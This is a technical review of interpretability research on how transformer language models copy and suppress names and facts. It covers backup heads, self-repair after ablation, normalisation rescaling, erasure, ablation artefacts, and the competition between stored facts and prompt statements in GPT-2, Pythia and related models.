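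There is independent evidence that one head itself changed function. Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M is one of the heads that copied the wrong name at the floor. Tigges and colleagues found that it began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, or roughly step 14,000. They also found that other heads often take over when one loses its function. A fixed list of heads from step 2,000 may therefore miss the ones that copy names in the finished model, so a researcher looking for a surviving heuristic would have to search for copying heads again at the end of training.

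Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, show how to make the direct measurements missing here. In six Pythia models, they ablated heads that retrieve the correct name and recorded how much every other component's direct write changed, holding the final normalisation scale at its value in the intact run. In each model they removed about 0.8 logits of support for Mary's lead. The copy suppression heads then subtracted 0.58 logits less from her lead at 410M but only 0.08 less at 12B, and their response was close to zero at 1B and 1.4B.

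These suppressors lower the correct name's logit, whereas the copy suppression heads that Tigges and colleagues describe in Pythia lower the repeated name's. The two results are compatible because the studies selected heads differently. Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose ablation hurt performance on the task, while Gupta and colleagues chose heads mainly by whether their weights suppress whatever token they attend to. To apply the same analysis to head 8.9, one would ablate the heads that copy John and check whether head 8.9 then subtracts less from the John logit.

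### Why copying might come first

Dahiya and Blondin leave open why training produces copying before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence consistent with the first idea. In four Pythia models, they measured the correct name's lead after each layer and how far it rose above its final value. This excess and the strength of copy suppression broadly developed together during training. However, they observed checkpoints without intervening on training, so the suppression may not have developed in response to the excess.

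For the second idea, Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of examples, the three symbols were different and the correct answer was the last one. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the correct answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance early in training. A common copying rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce a dip, although the experiment does not show what happens inside the models.

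How often the exception appears also matters. In a larger experiment, Dahiya and Blondin mixed naming sentences into ordinary text. When these made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on new names dipped below 50% and then recovered to about 90%. At 30%, the main run showed no such dip, and final accuracy on new names was lower, at 75.7%.

### An early shortcut in a synthetic language

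Liao and Liang (2026) also studied an early heuristic in *Shortcut Before Circuit*. They trained models with 26 million parameters on documents written in a made-up language, which state facts about entities. In each document, one fact has an old value that appears several times, followed by a new value that appears once. The document ends with a question about the current value.

The models could earn some reward without finding the right fact. Every statement has four tokens, so if d statements come between the update and the question, the answer is 4d + 6 tokens from the end. When d is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, copying the value at one fixed distance gives the right answer a third of the time. Two models that never got beyond this stage finished with accuracies of 32.6% and 32.5%. They were also almost always wrong on a separate check that requires matching a value to its fact.

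In the main experiment, the models then acquired a retrieval circuit, often abruptly, and all 75 runs ended with an accuracy of at least 99.9%. The fixed-distance shortcut gives the wrong value on most documents, so at that accuracy it no longer determined the answers. High accuracy does not show whether the shortcut had disappeared, was inhibited by the retrieval circuit, or was only outweighed by it.

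Liao and Liang designed their main experiments to answer a different question, namely which rule the models use to choose between the old and new values. In training, the newest value was always the rarest, so a model could answer correctly by choosing either the newest or the rarest. The researchers edited documents to make the old value rare and the new one common, while keeping the correct answer the same. In 32 of the 75 runs, the model shifted towards the more common value on over 80% of documents in the last test before retrieval emerged. These models did not yet have a circuit for finding the right fact, so the shift may not reflect a preference for frequent values, despite looking like one.

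Even after retrieval had formed, the results of this test varied widely between runs that used the same kind of data. Retrieval formed at much more consistent times, and it formed earlier when documents repeated the old value more often. Dahiya and Blondin's two 160M models show a similar contrast. Copying preceded suppression in both, but only the released model's copying heads later became helpful. What happened to an early heuristic in one training run may therefore not happen in another.

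Liao and Liang's main experiments change the documents and leave the retrieval circuit intact. To find out whether the shortcut survives, one could ablate that circuit and see whether the models go back to copying from a fixed distance. A less invasive check would be to compare the logit of the value at that distance with the logits of other wrong values in the same document.

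## Other effects of ablation that look like released inhibition

Suppose someone ablated the retrieval circuit in Liao and Liang's models and found that the components behind the fixed-distance shortcut now wrote more to the output. The increase could come from released inhibition or from several side effects of ablation. Later components can compensate for the loss, and the final normalisation can scale up everything that remains. Ablation can also expose an early write that other components normally erase, and the replacement value can push the output toward the wrong answer. In the naming task, any of these side effects could raise John's logit even if the task circuit never inhibited copying.

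### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Removing all three Name Mover Heads only slightly reduces GPT-2 small's lead for Mary, because other heads take over the copying. The lead fell by 5% in the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper and by 11% when Gong and colleagues removed the same heads in 2026. The lead before removal was smaller in the later experiment, so the conditions were not identical.

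Wang and colleagues took the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the logit difference after the removal and named them Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble Name Movers. Two attend equally to Mary and John and copy both names. One attends more to the first John and copies him, and the last seems to copy the subjects of clauses, which here means the second John. Half of the backups therefore copy John to some extent before any ablation.

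These heads could easily mislead a search for a released heuristic. If a researcher listed the heads whose direct writes grow most after the ablation, the backups would be near the top. But in Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backups' combined contribution to Mary's lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so on balance the growth supported the correct name. Only a head that writes more to John after the ablation, relative to an unrelated name, is a candidate for released copying. A head that copies both names might write more to each of them, and those increases would mostly cancel in the logit difference.

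### The Hydra effect in a larger model

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation, which they call the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Their prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts, one at a time, and measured how much every layer wrote to the intact model's top answer. In their examples, attention layer 20 wrote much more to that answer after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Many MLP layers that had been subtracting from the answer now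 subtracted less.

Across the whole dataset, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit when a middle layer was ablated. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation when an early layer was ablated. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

Self-repair is less regular for single heads. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models on ordinary text and found that the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. A rise in John's logit on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of released inhibition.

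### Why growth does not prove earlier inhibition

An MLP layer that subtracts less after an ablation was suppressing the answer beforehand, whereas an attention layer that adds more may have had no notable effect before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy models. An early component outputs x, which equals the input u in the intact model, and a later component adds f, so the final output is y = x + f. Ablation sets x to 0.

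| | f, intact | y, intact | f, after ablation | y, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair: f = u unless x = u | 0 | u | u | u |

In both models f rises by u and the output stays the same, so a list of changes in direct writes would not distinguish them. The value of f before the ablation does, because it is negative in one model and zero in the other.

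In the self-repair model, f is zero only when x has exactly its normal value. Doubling x would switch f on, just as removing x does, whereas a stronger inhibitor should suppress f more. The fact that f was zero while x was present therefore does not show that x inhibited f. To test for inhibition, researchers can strengthen the task circuit's signal as well as weaken it, and check whether the heuristic's write goes down when the signal is stronger and up when it is weaker.

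Ahmad and colleagues argue that real backups are closer to inhibited components than to the switch in this toy model. Seven heads in GPT-2 small opposed the Name Movers' signal in proportion to its strength, and five of them were backups. On this account, the backups' support for Mary was held back all along. But the coupling was weak. For each unit the signal fell, the most responsive backup, head 11.2, contributed 0.13 more to the correct name's lead, while head 10.7, the copy suppression head, contributed 0.89 more. These slopes also describe the difference between the two names, so they do not show that anything held back the copying of John.

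Another test is to cut only the direct connection between heads. Gupta and colleagues first ablated retrieval heads completely, which raised the average contribution of a selected group of backup heads. When they instead removed only what the retrieval heads sent directly to the backups' inputs, the backups' contribution barely changed or fell slightly. Copy suppression heads subtracted less when they lost their direct input from the retrieval heads. The retrieval heads therefore seem to drive the copy suppression heads directly but do not inhibit the backups directly. The backups must be responding to the complete ablation through some other route, perhaps through components in between.

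Rushing and Nanda speculate that many heads may be able to do the same task, and that each may respond to a signal in the residual stream that the task still needs doing. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backups also started copying names. On more varied text, the backups sometimes copy names without any intervention. If completing the task removes the signal, the backups are inactive because the signal is missing, and whether to call that inhibition is partly a matter of definition. Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against this idea. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads belong to a circuit too complex for several layers to repeat easily.

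### Freezing components to measure compensation

A researcher can measure how much a component's response matters by freezing it. This means ablating the task circuit while holding the component at its output from the intact run. Gong and colleagues define the repair due to a component u as

repair(u) = (score with C ablated) − (score with C ablated and u frozen)

where C is the set of ablated heads. When they froze the eight documented backups, Mary's lead fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their own search method ranked highest cost 0.90, and freezing eight random heads cost 0.27, with a large uncertainty of 0.37.

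The same procedure works for a suspected heuristic H. In the earlier example of upstream inhibition, H added 1 to John's logit in the intact model and 3 after the ablation, and the logit difference fell from +2 to −3. With H frozen at 1, the difference would fall only to −1, so released copying accounts for 2 logits of the 5-logit fall, although John would still win without it. If freezing H did not change the result, H's growth could not explain any of the reversal.

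One should also freeze the backups and late MLP layers while leaving H free. These components can compensate by raising Mary's logit at the same time as copying returns, so the reversal may be small or absent even if the inhibition was strong. Freezing whole layers is crude, but it is safer than freezing a short fixed list of neurons, which Rushing and Nanda's results suggest will not be enough. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M and listed the ten neurons in the last MLP layer that compensated most on each token. No neuron was on that list for more than 16% of the tokens.

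Comparing the effects of other ablations can show whether the growth is specific to the task circuit. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. They repeated their ranking with each of these sets removed. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head only 40% of the time, compared with 94% after removing the real Name Movers. If copying of John grew as much after such matched removals as after removing the Name Movers, the growth would be a general response to damage, not a release from the task circuit.

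### A search that found almost no backup

Not every circuit has backups that are easy to find. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for them in a task about living and non-living causes. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model's score was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of a similar number of nouns for things and events.

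For each model, they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and kept the smallest top-ranked set that restored at least 85% of the score difference between the two kinds of prompt. This circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and roughly 7% to 13% in the others. They then deleted the circuit and repeated the search on the remaining connections. The best new circuit restored at most 0.04% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best new circuit restored 1.6% to 5.6%.

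Punzo and colleagues caution that their search could have missed a more widely distributed backup. A backup is also harder to find here than in the naming experiments, because one of the most important connections in their circuits runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which processes the verb for later components. Deleting that connection may deprive a backup of the information it needs. Removing the Name Movers, which sit near the end of GPT-2 small, leaves the names and the steering signal available to other heads.

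The result still shows that we cannot explain away a returning heuristic by assuming compensation. It does not rule out that a heuristic returned in these models, because the search looked for connections that restore the correct preference, and components that produced some other, simpler answer would not have scored well.

### How normalisation enlarges the remaining logits

Normalisation can increase a write's effect on the logits even when no component has changed its output. If an ablation lowers the standard deviation σ of the final residual stream, the model divides every remaining write by a smaller number.

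To see by how much, leave aside the constant b(t) that the normalisation adds to each token's logit. The intact logit is then (r · w)/σ, where r is the residual stream and w is the token's output direction. Suppose the ablation changes the stream by Δh and the scale factor to σ′, and no later component responds. The new logit is

(r · w + Δh · w)/σ′ = (σ/σ′) · (logit + d)

where d = (Δh · w)/σ is the change in the ablated head's direct write. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

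change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · d

Take a token with a logit of 10 and a head that adds 0.5 to it. If ablating the head gives a ratio σ/σ′ of 1.02, the change is

0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so 38% of the loss appears repaired, although no other component compensated for it. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a head in the last layer could shrink the residual stream by about 5%. A 5% reduction would hide the loss completely in this example, because 9.5/0.95 = 10.

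The effect on John could mislead a researcher. Suppose his logit is 8 and the ablated head contributes nothing to it. With a ratio of 1.02, the logit rises to 8.16, which looks like a small release of inhibition. Comparing John with an unrelated name, such as Alice, reduces the error but does not remove it, because rescaling also widens the gaps between logits. A lead of 5 over Alice becomes 5.1.

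Rescaling alone cannot make John overtake Mary. Let m and j be the logits that Mary and John would have after the ablation without rescaling. Rescaling multiplies both by k = σ/σ′, which is positive, so the new difference, k(m − j), has the same sign as m − j.

The constants b(t) allow a small exception, because the model adds them after the division. Suppose the residual stream contributes 0.50 in Mary's favour and the constants contribute 0.49 in John's. Mary leads by 0.01, but if k is 0.97, the stream's contribution shrinks to 0.485 and John leads by 0.005. A near tie can flip in this way, but a change from +2 to −3 needs another explanation unless the constants for the two names differ greatly. The rule has no exception in the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, because it uses RMSNorm, which has no such constants.

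Ahmad and colleagues use the same argument for individual components. Rescaling by a positive factor can make a component's opposition to the correct answer larger or smaller, but it cannot turn it into support. When they pushed an earlier signal far past its opposite value, one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B went from −2.86 to +4.08 on true statements. They calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of this change. The residual stream had grown, which made all remaining writes count for about 11% less, so researchers have to measure the direction of the rescaling in each experiment.

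### How large the rescaling is in practice

In most of Rushing and Nanda's measurements, the stream shrank. They ablated head 11.2 of Pythia-160M and, out of a million tokens of text, examined the 2% to which the head contributed most. The ratio σ/σ′ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This is probably because a large contribution from a head points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the total.

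Pythia-160M computes the attention and MLP parts of each layer in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Any repair after ablating such a head must come from the normalisation's rescaling. For one of these heads, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across models and layers. This figure depends heavily on how they calculated it. The repair on a single token can be many times larger than the direct effect, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. They point out that an average of 30% could therefore also mean that the repair exceeds the whole direct effect on about 30% of tokens and is small on the rest. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists,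 not as a precise measurement.

Holding the scale factor at its value from the intact run during the ablated run controls for rescaling. Gong and colleagues did this when they looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, so most of it did not come from rescaling. The average growth of all the other heads fell below zero, so much of their apparent growth had come from rescaling.

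Freezing the final normalisation's scale factor does not remove every effect of normalisation, because GPT-2 also normalises the input to each attention and MLP layer. An ablation in layer 8 can therefore enlarge the signals that a copying head in layer 9 reads, and the head might then attend more to John and write more to his logit. This would be a real change in the heuristic's own activation. Comparing a run that freezes only the final scale factor with one that freezes all of them would show how much of the change came from the earlier normalisation steps.

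### Erasure that looks like suppression

Later components sometimes remove an earlier component's output from the residual stream after other components have used it. This can look like a heuristic being suppressed. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) give a clear example from GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

To track how much of a head's output b remains in the residual stream a, they used the projection ratio:

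(a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing is left along its direction. For head 0.2, it rose to about 1 once the head had written, stayed there through the next layer, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output.

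Janiak and colleagues then deleted head 0.2's output only from the values that these six heads read. The projection ratio stayed at 0.91 after layer 2, so about 85% of the erasure in that layer depended on reading what head 0.2 had written.

Direct logit attribution is misleading for such a pair. It counts everything head 0.2 wrote as that head's contribution, even though most of it never reaches the end of the network, and counts the erasing heads as making an opposing contribution. Janiak and colleagues compared the two contributions to the difference between the model's top two predictions and found a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what head 0.2 appeared to contribute.

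Suppose that in the naming task an early head's output happens to point partly towards John's logit. The head adds 2 to that logit, and later heads remove 1.8. A table of direct writes would show one component that promotes John and a group that suppresses John.

The four-run test would not expose the mistake. Ablating the erasing heads raises John's logit by 1.8 and leaves the early head's own write unchanged. If these two contributions are all that matters, the logit difference is −0.2 with both active, −2 without the erasing heads, 0 without the early head, and 0 without either. The interaction is

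−0.2 − (−2) − 0 + 0 = 1.8

That is the pattern of responsive output suppression, and the description is partly correct, because the later heads do cancel a write in response to it. But it is a mistake to treat the early write as a heuristic. It may carry information unrelated to who is in the sentence, and its direction may raise John's logit only by coincidence. Ablating the erasing heads would then produce the answer "John" from leftover information that the model normally erases.

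Varying the prompts can help distinguish a copying heuristic from an accidental write that promotes one particular name. A copying heuristic promotes whichever name occurs twice, so if John is replaced with Peter throughout the sentence, it should promote Peter, whereas an accidental write would still promote John. Unlike an analysis of a single sentence, Wang and colleagues' dataset gives some protection against confusing the two, because it has many prompts with random names and a constant push towards one name averages out.

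Patching is a more direct test. Janiak and colleagues chose prompts on which head 0.2 seemed to support the model's answer, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". They replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts. Its direct write still favoured "bottom" over "top" by about as much as before, so the head could not have been using the sentence to choose between them. The same replacement strongly changed the contributions of the other heads they tested. A head that copies names should likewise lose its preference for John when its input comes from a text that doesn't mention him.

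Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so their results are little help in estimating how common the problem is. McGrath and colleagues' findings on late MLP layers suggest that larger models also cancel earlier writes, though those layers were acting on the model's actual prediction.

### When the replacement value supplies the answer

Every ablation replaces the original output with something else, and the replacement can itself favour John. Suppose a model has no copying heuristic. The task heads add 4 to Mary's logit lead over John and everything else adds 1, for a total of 5. Removing the task heads should leave Mary ahead by 1. But if a researcher replaces their outputs with those from a prompt where John is the correct answer, the heads now add 4 in John's favour, so Mary's lead becomes 1 − 4 = −3 and the model answers "John".

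Pythia-2.8B can tell which of three sports an athlete plays. When researchers removed this information by replacing the relevant activations with averages (mean ablation), accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance level. When they instead used activations from other prompts (resample ablation), accuracy fell to 0%, because the replacements favoured a particular wrong sport.

Zero ablation can do the same without any donor prompt. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale from +1 (the original prompt) to −1 (a partner prompt with the opposite answer), a replacement value v has the position

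λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

Here a is the component's activation on the prompt, a′ is its activation on the partner prompt, and m is the midpoint between them. If a component's activation is 6 when Mary is correct and 4 when John is correct, then on the first prompt m is 5 and λ = v − 5. Setting the activation to zero gives λ = −5, a signal for John five times as strong as a real prompt would produce. On the partner prompt, where John is correct, setting it to zero gives λ = +5. Zero ablation would push the model towards John on both prompts, and on the first this could be mistaken for the return of a heuristic.

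Mean ablation does better on average, but not on every prompt. For the two Name Movers that Ahmad and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6 and 9.9, the mean fell almost exactly at λ = 0 for the median prompt pair. It fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 8% of pairs with head 9.9 and 40% with head 9.6. This happens when a head responds almost identically to the two prompts, because the denominator of λ is then so small that even a slight distance from the midpoint makes λ large in magnitude.

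The choice of method can even change which head seems responsible and whether it appears to support or inhibit. An experiment from 2026 on the open model Gemma-2 2B looked for the attention head that drives an internal feature for repeated words. These are the changes in the feature's activation when four heads in layer 12 were each ablated in two ways:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
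| 12.0 | −19% | +4% |
| 12.2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 12.3 | −57% | +7% |
| 12.6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation identifies head 12.3 as the main source of the feature, but that result disappears with mean ablation. The largest effect under mean ablation comes from ablating head 12.2, which makes the feature stronger. Someone who ran only mean ablation might conclude that head 12.2 had been inhibiting the feature. These results come from one layer and one main run, but they show that a rise after a single kind of ablation is poor evidence of released inhibition.

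A better test uses several ablation methods and measures what each replacement contributes. One can multiply the inserted vector by John's output direction, as in direct logit attribution, and subtract the result from John's rise. This removes only the direct contribution, and the replacement also affects later components, so it helps to draw donors from many prompts with unrelated names, or to use an average over such prompts, like the control means of Dahiya and Blondin. If John's lead over an unrelated name grows under mean ablation and with many donors, the replacement is unlikely to be the cause. If it grows only under zero ablation, or only when the donor's correct answer is John, the intervention probably created the heuristic's answer.

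## Stored facts against statements in the prompt

In the naming task, both competing names appear in the prompt. In a related group of experiments, the prompt states something false, such as "iPhone was developed by Google", and then repeats the sentence without its last word. The model can complete it with "Apple", the fact it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. Copying is the heuristic here, and the task circuit is whatever makes the model give the stored fact.

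Treating the copied answer as wrong is partly a convention, because users often want a model to use new information from the prompt. In the naming task, GPT-2 small assigns Mary the higher probability on more than 99% of prompts, but in the best-known version of the stored-fact task it copies the false statement on about 96%. Ablating the components that support the fact can therefore switch the model to copying only on the few remaining prompts.

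### Scaling one head up or down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts.

Most of their experiments on heads use Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 attention heads. They took 100 prompts on which the model gave the memorised capital and 100 on which it copied the false one. For each head, they calculated the direct write to the memorised capital's logit minus that to the copied capital's. They chose head 15.7 as a "memory head" and head 19.14 as an "in-context head", and multiplied the value vectors of these two heads by various factors.

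Head 15.7 had the largest effect. Multiplying its output by a negative factor (−0.7 worked best on the trial prompts) raised the share of copied answers on the full dataset from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Multiplying by zero would have been an ablation, but a negative factor also reverses the head's output. Some of the change may therefore come from the reversed output actively suppressing the memorised fact, much as a badly chosen replacement value can make the naming model more likely to answer John.

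The opposite change was harder to produce. Strengthening head 15.7 raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%.

These results do not show whether head 15.7 raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London", because Yu and colleagues report only the difference between the two. An analysis of the head's weights showed that it mainly promotes words related to geography. When they scaled the head in the same way on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, both memorised and copied answers became less common. The head therefore seems to supply geographical knowledge rather than control in general whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt.

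Yu and colleagues suggest that weakening head 15.7 may make the model attend more to the prompt. That would be upstream inhibition, which is possible because head 19.14 is four layers later, so head 15.7's output could affect it. They did not test this, but one could set head 15.7's output to zero and measure head 19.14's attention to "London".

A simpler possible explanation is that the intervention changed how the model begins its answer, and the copying followed from that. After the intervention, the number of answers that began "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of the answers with this opening gave the copied city. Once an answer repeats the first words of the false sentence, the prompt makes the false city a likely way to finish it.

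### How GPT-2 small favours the fact

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) measures the stored answer and the answer copied from the prompt separately. It uses 10,000 prompts built from CounterFact in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the copied word's lead over the stored one.

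The heads that contributed most to the copied word's lead included 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three Name Mover Heads from the naming task. Heads 7.2, 7.10 and 10.10 also contributed to it. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together made up about 70% of all the heads' contributions against it.

These two heads attend mainly to the false answer in the prompt, here "Google", and lower its logit. Their average direct writes to that logit were −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any heads in the model. This fits head 10.7's general tendency to suppress words that the model is about to copy. The two heads do not favour the fact by promoting it, since their writes to its logit were below the average for their layers.

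When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, a drop of about 84%. Since the two heads give the fact little direct support, the share probably fell because the copied word's logit rose, but they report only the change in answers. Comparing the copied word's logit with an unrelated company's, before and after the ablation, would test this.

They also strengthened the heads by multiplying the attention weight from the last position to the false answer by five. They did this after the softmax, so the weights on other words stayed the same. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

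This is a large intervention. It would lower the copied word's logit by a further 4 × (1.13 + 1.05), or about 8.7, if the two GPT-2 heads' writes came entirely from the false answer and nothing else responded. The result shows that enough suppression can put the fact's logit above the copied word's, but the intact model applies far less suppression.

### What "competition of mechanisms" can mean

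Ortu and colleagues describe recall and copying as competing mechanisms. For whole layers, they measure the competition as

Δ = (write to the copied word's logit) − (write to the fact's logit)

and they say that a layer with a negative Δ suppresses copying. But as with Mary and John, the difference is the same whether a layer raises "Apple" or lowers "Google", so "competition" covers both outweighing and output suppression.

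The separate readings for heads 10.7 and 11.10 distinguish these two cases and favour output suppression. The order of the layers rules out a third possibility, upstream inhibition, for the main copying heads, because all six named above are in layers 7 to 10, too early for either suppressor to change them on the same prompt. The suppressors could only inhibit later components, such as the last MLP layers or other heads in layer 11.

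It is less certain on this task whether the suppression is fixed or responsive. In the naming task, the two heads weakened when they lost their input from the Name Movers. A similar response is therefore likely here, but Ortu and colleagues did not ablate the copying heads to check.

The results of Jin, Cao and colleagues (*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, 2024) look more like outweighing. They studied false statements about capitals in eight models, from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA2-13B. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they checked which word each important head promoted most. Some heads mostly promoted the stored fact and others the word in the prompt, so each group seemed to strengthen its own answer.

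To choose heads to remove, they used a form of path patching. For heads that favour the prompt, the altered prompt had an unknown-word token in place of the false capital, and the measure was the change in the copied answer's advantage over the fact. Setting the heads that opposed one answer to zero made that answer more common:

| Model | Factual answers, intact | Factual answers, prompt-favouring heads removed | Copied answers, intact | Copied answers, fact-favouring heads removed |
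|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

The last column clearly shows copying becoming more common after an ablation, but the evidence that copying had only been outweighed is incomplete. A list of the words that heads promote most would miss a head that works by lowering the score of "Rome". Path patching also leaves out any effect that one head has through another, but later heads can change their output when earlier ones are removed. Jin and colleagues do not report whether the output of the prompt-favouring heads increased after the fact-favouring heads were removed.

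### A replication with other prompts and models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments. They confirmed that in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, the heads that favour the fact do so by lowering the copied word's logit.

Dotsinski and colleagues also found a fault in the data. The prompts were supposed to concern facts that the model could give when the prompt contained no false statement. In GPT-2 small, the fact was the top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 sentences, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. If a model has not stored a fact, nothing competes with copying. They therefore built new datasets and removed such cases.

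They use the word "ablation" for multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which strengthens the heads instead of removing them. On the new GPT-2 dataset, this raised the factual share from 4.98% to 46.15%, close to the original result. The effect varied with the prompt's first word. With "Validate" in place of "Redefine", the share rose from 6.28% to 50.16%, but with "Review" it rose only from 1.90% to 30.83%.

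Changing the second sentence to a question had a larger effect. With prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 small gave the fact about half the time without any intervention. Strengthening the heads cut the number of copied answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised the number of factual answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. The other 1,403 answers were neither copied nor factual. Dotsinski and colleagues report a factual share of 94% after the intervention, which excludes these other answers. Out of all 4,329 prompts, the share was about 64%.

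This is good evidence that the heads remove support from the copied word without supplying the fact. If they promoted the fact, most of the lost copies should have become factual answers. When the heads suppress a word, the model outputs whichever other word has the most support.

The intervention also failed in many subject areas. Strengthening the heads made the fact the more common answer for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecommunications, but in every other area the model still mostly copied. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most of these asked which company made a product. The effect was even weaker on 228 prompts from a different dataset, although that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

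Product names may explain the difference, because many contain the answer. "Microsoft Office 2007" includes its maker's name, so a model can answer "Microsoft" by copying from the subject of the sentence. In these cases, the "factual" answer does not require a stored fact, and the experiment sets one kind of copying against another.

### Falsehoods or copying in general

To measure how much these hints matter, Campregher and colleagues split the prompts by whether the subject contained the correct answer, which it did in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten, GPT-2 small gave the fact on 71% of prompts with a hint but only 23% of those without one. On the prompts without a hint, 45% of answers were neither the fact nor the false answer. In Pythia-6.9B, where fewer prompts contained hints, the intervention raised the share of factual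 answers on prompts without a hint from about 30% to about 40%.

They also repeated the experiment with different sentence structures. The next table shows how many factual answers GPT-2 small gave out of 10,000 when the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the false answer was multiplied by each of four factors. A factor of 1 leaves the model intact.

| First sentence | Second sentence | × 0 | × 1 | × 5 | × 10 |
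|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Plain statement | 65 | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| "Consider [subject]. It …" | Plain statement | 506 | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| "Many people know [subject]. It …" | "Many people know [subject]. It …" | 2 | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |

The first row contains almost the same figures as Ortu and colleagues' ablation, 412 falling to 65. Setting just one attention weight in each head to zero was therefore enough to reproduce the drop, so the heads seem to affect the output almost entirely by attending to the false answer.

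The second row is a better test of the heads' ordinary role, because the intact model gives the fact more often when the two sentences differ. In that row, zeroing the two weights removed 1,680 of 2,186 factual answers. In the last row, the intact model gave only ten factual answers, which shows how strongly exact repetition favours copying.

These results don't show what triggers the suppression. The heads might suppress words that the model treats as false, or they might suppress any copied word, true or false. Ortu and colleagues had called them factual recall heads, but also noted that earlier work had found the same heads suppressing copying in general.

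To decide between the two accounts, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answer with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", so that copying gives the correct answer. Strengthening the heads should then make the model answer correctly less often if they suppress copying in general, but should have little effect on accuracy if they suppress only falsehoods.

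The correct answer did become less common. In GPT-2 small, the correct answer's share fell below 90% when the heads' attention to the stated answer was multiplied by five, and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. In Pythia-6.9B, the share fell below 70% at a factor of ten, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also". Strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small had little effect on the original prompts at factors up to ten, so scaling attention does not by itself explain the drop.

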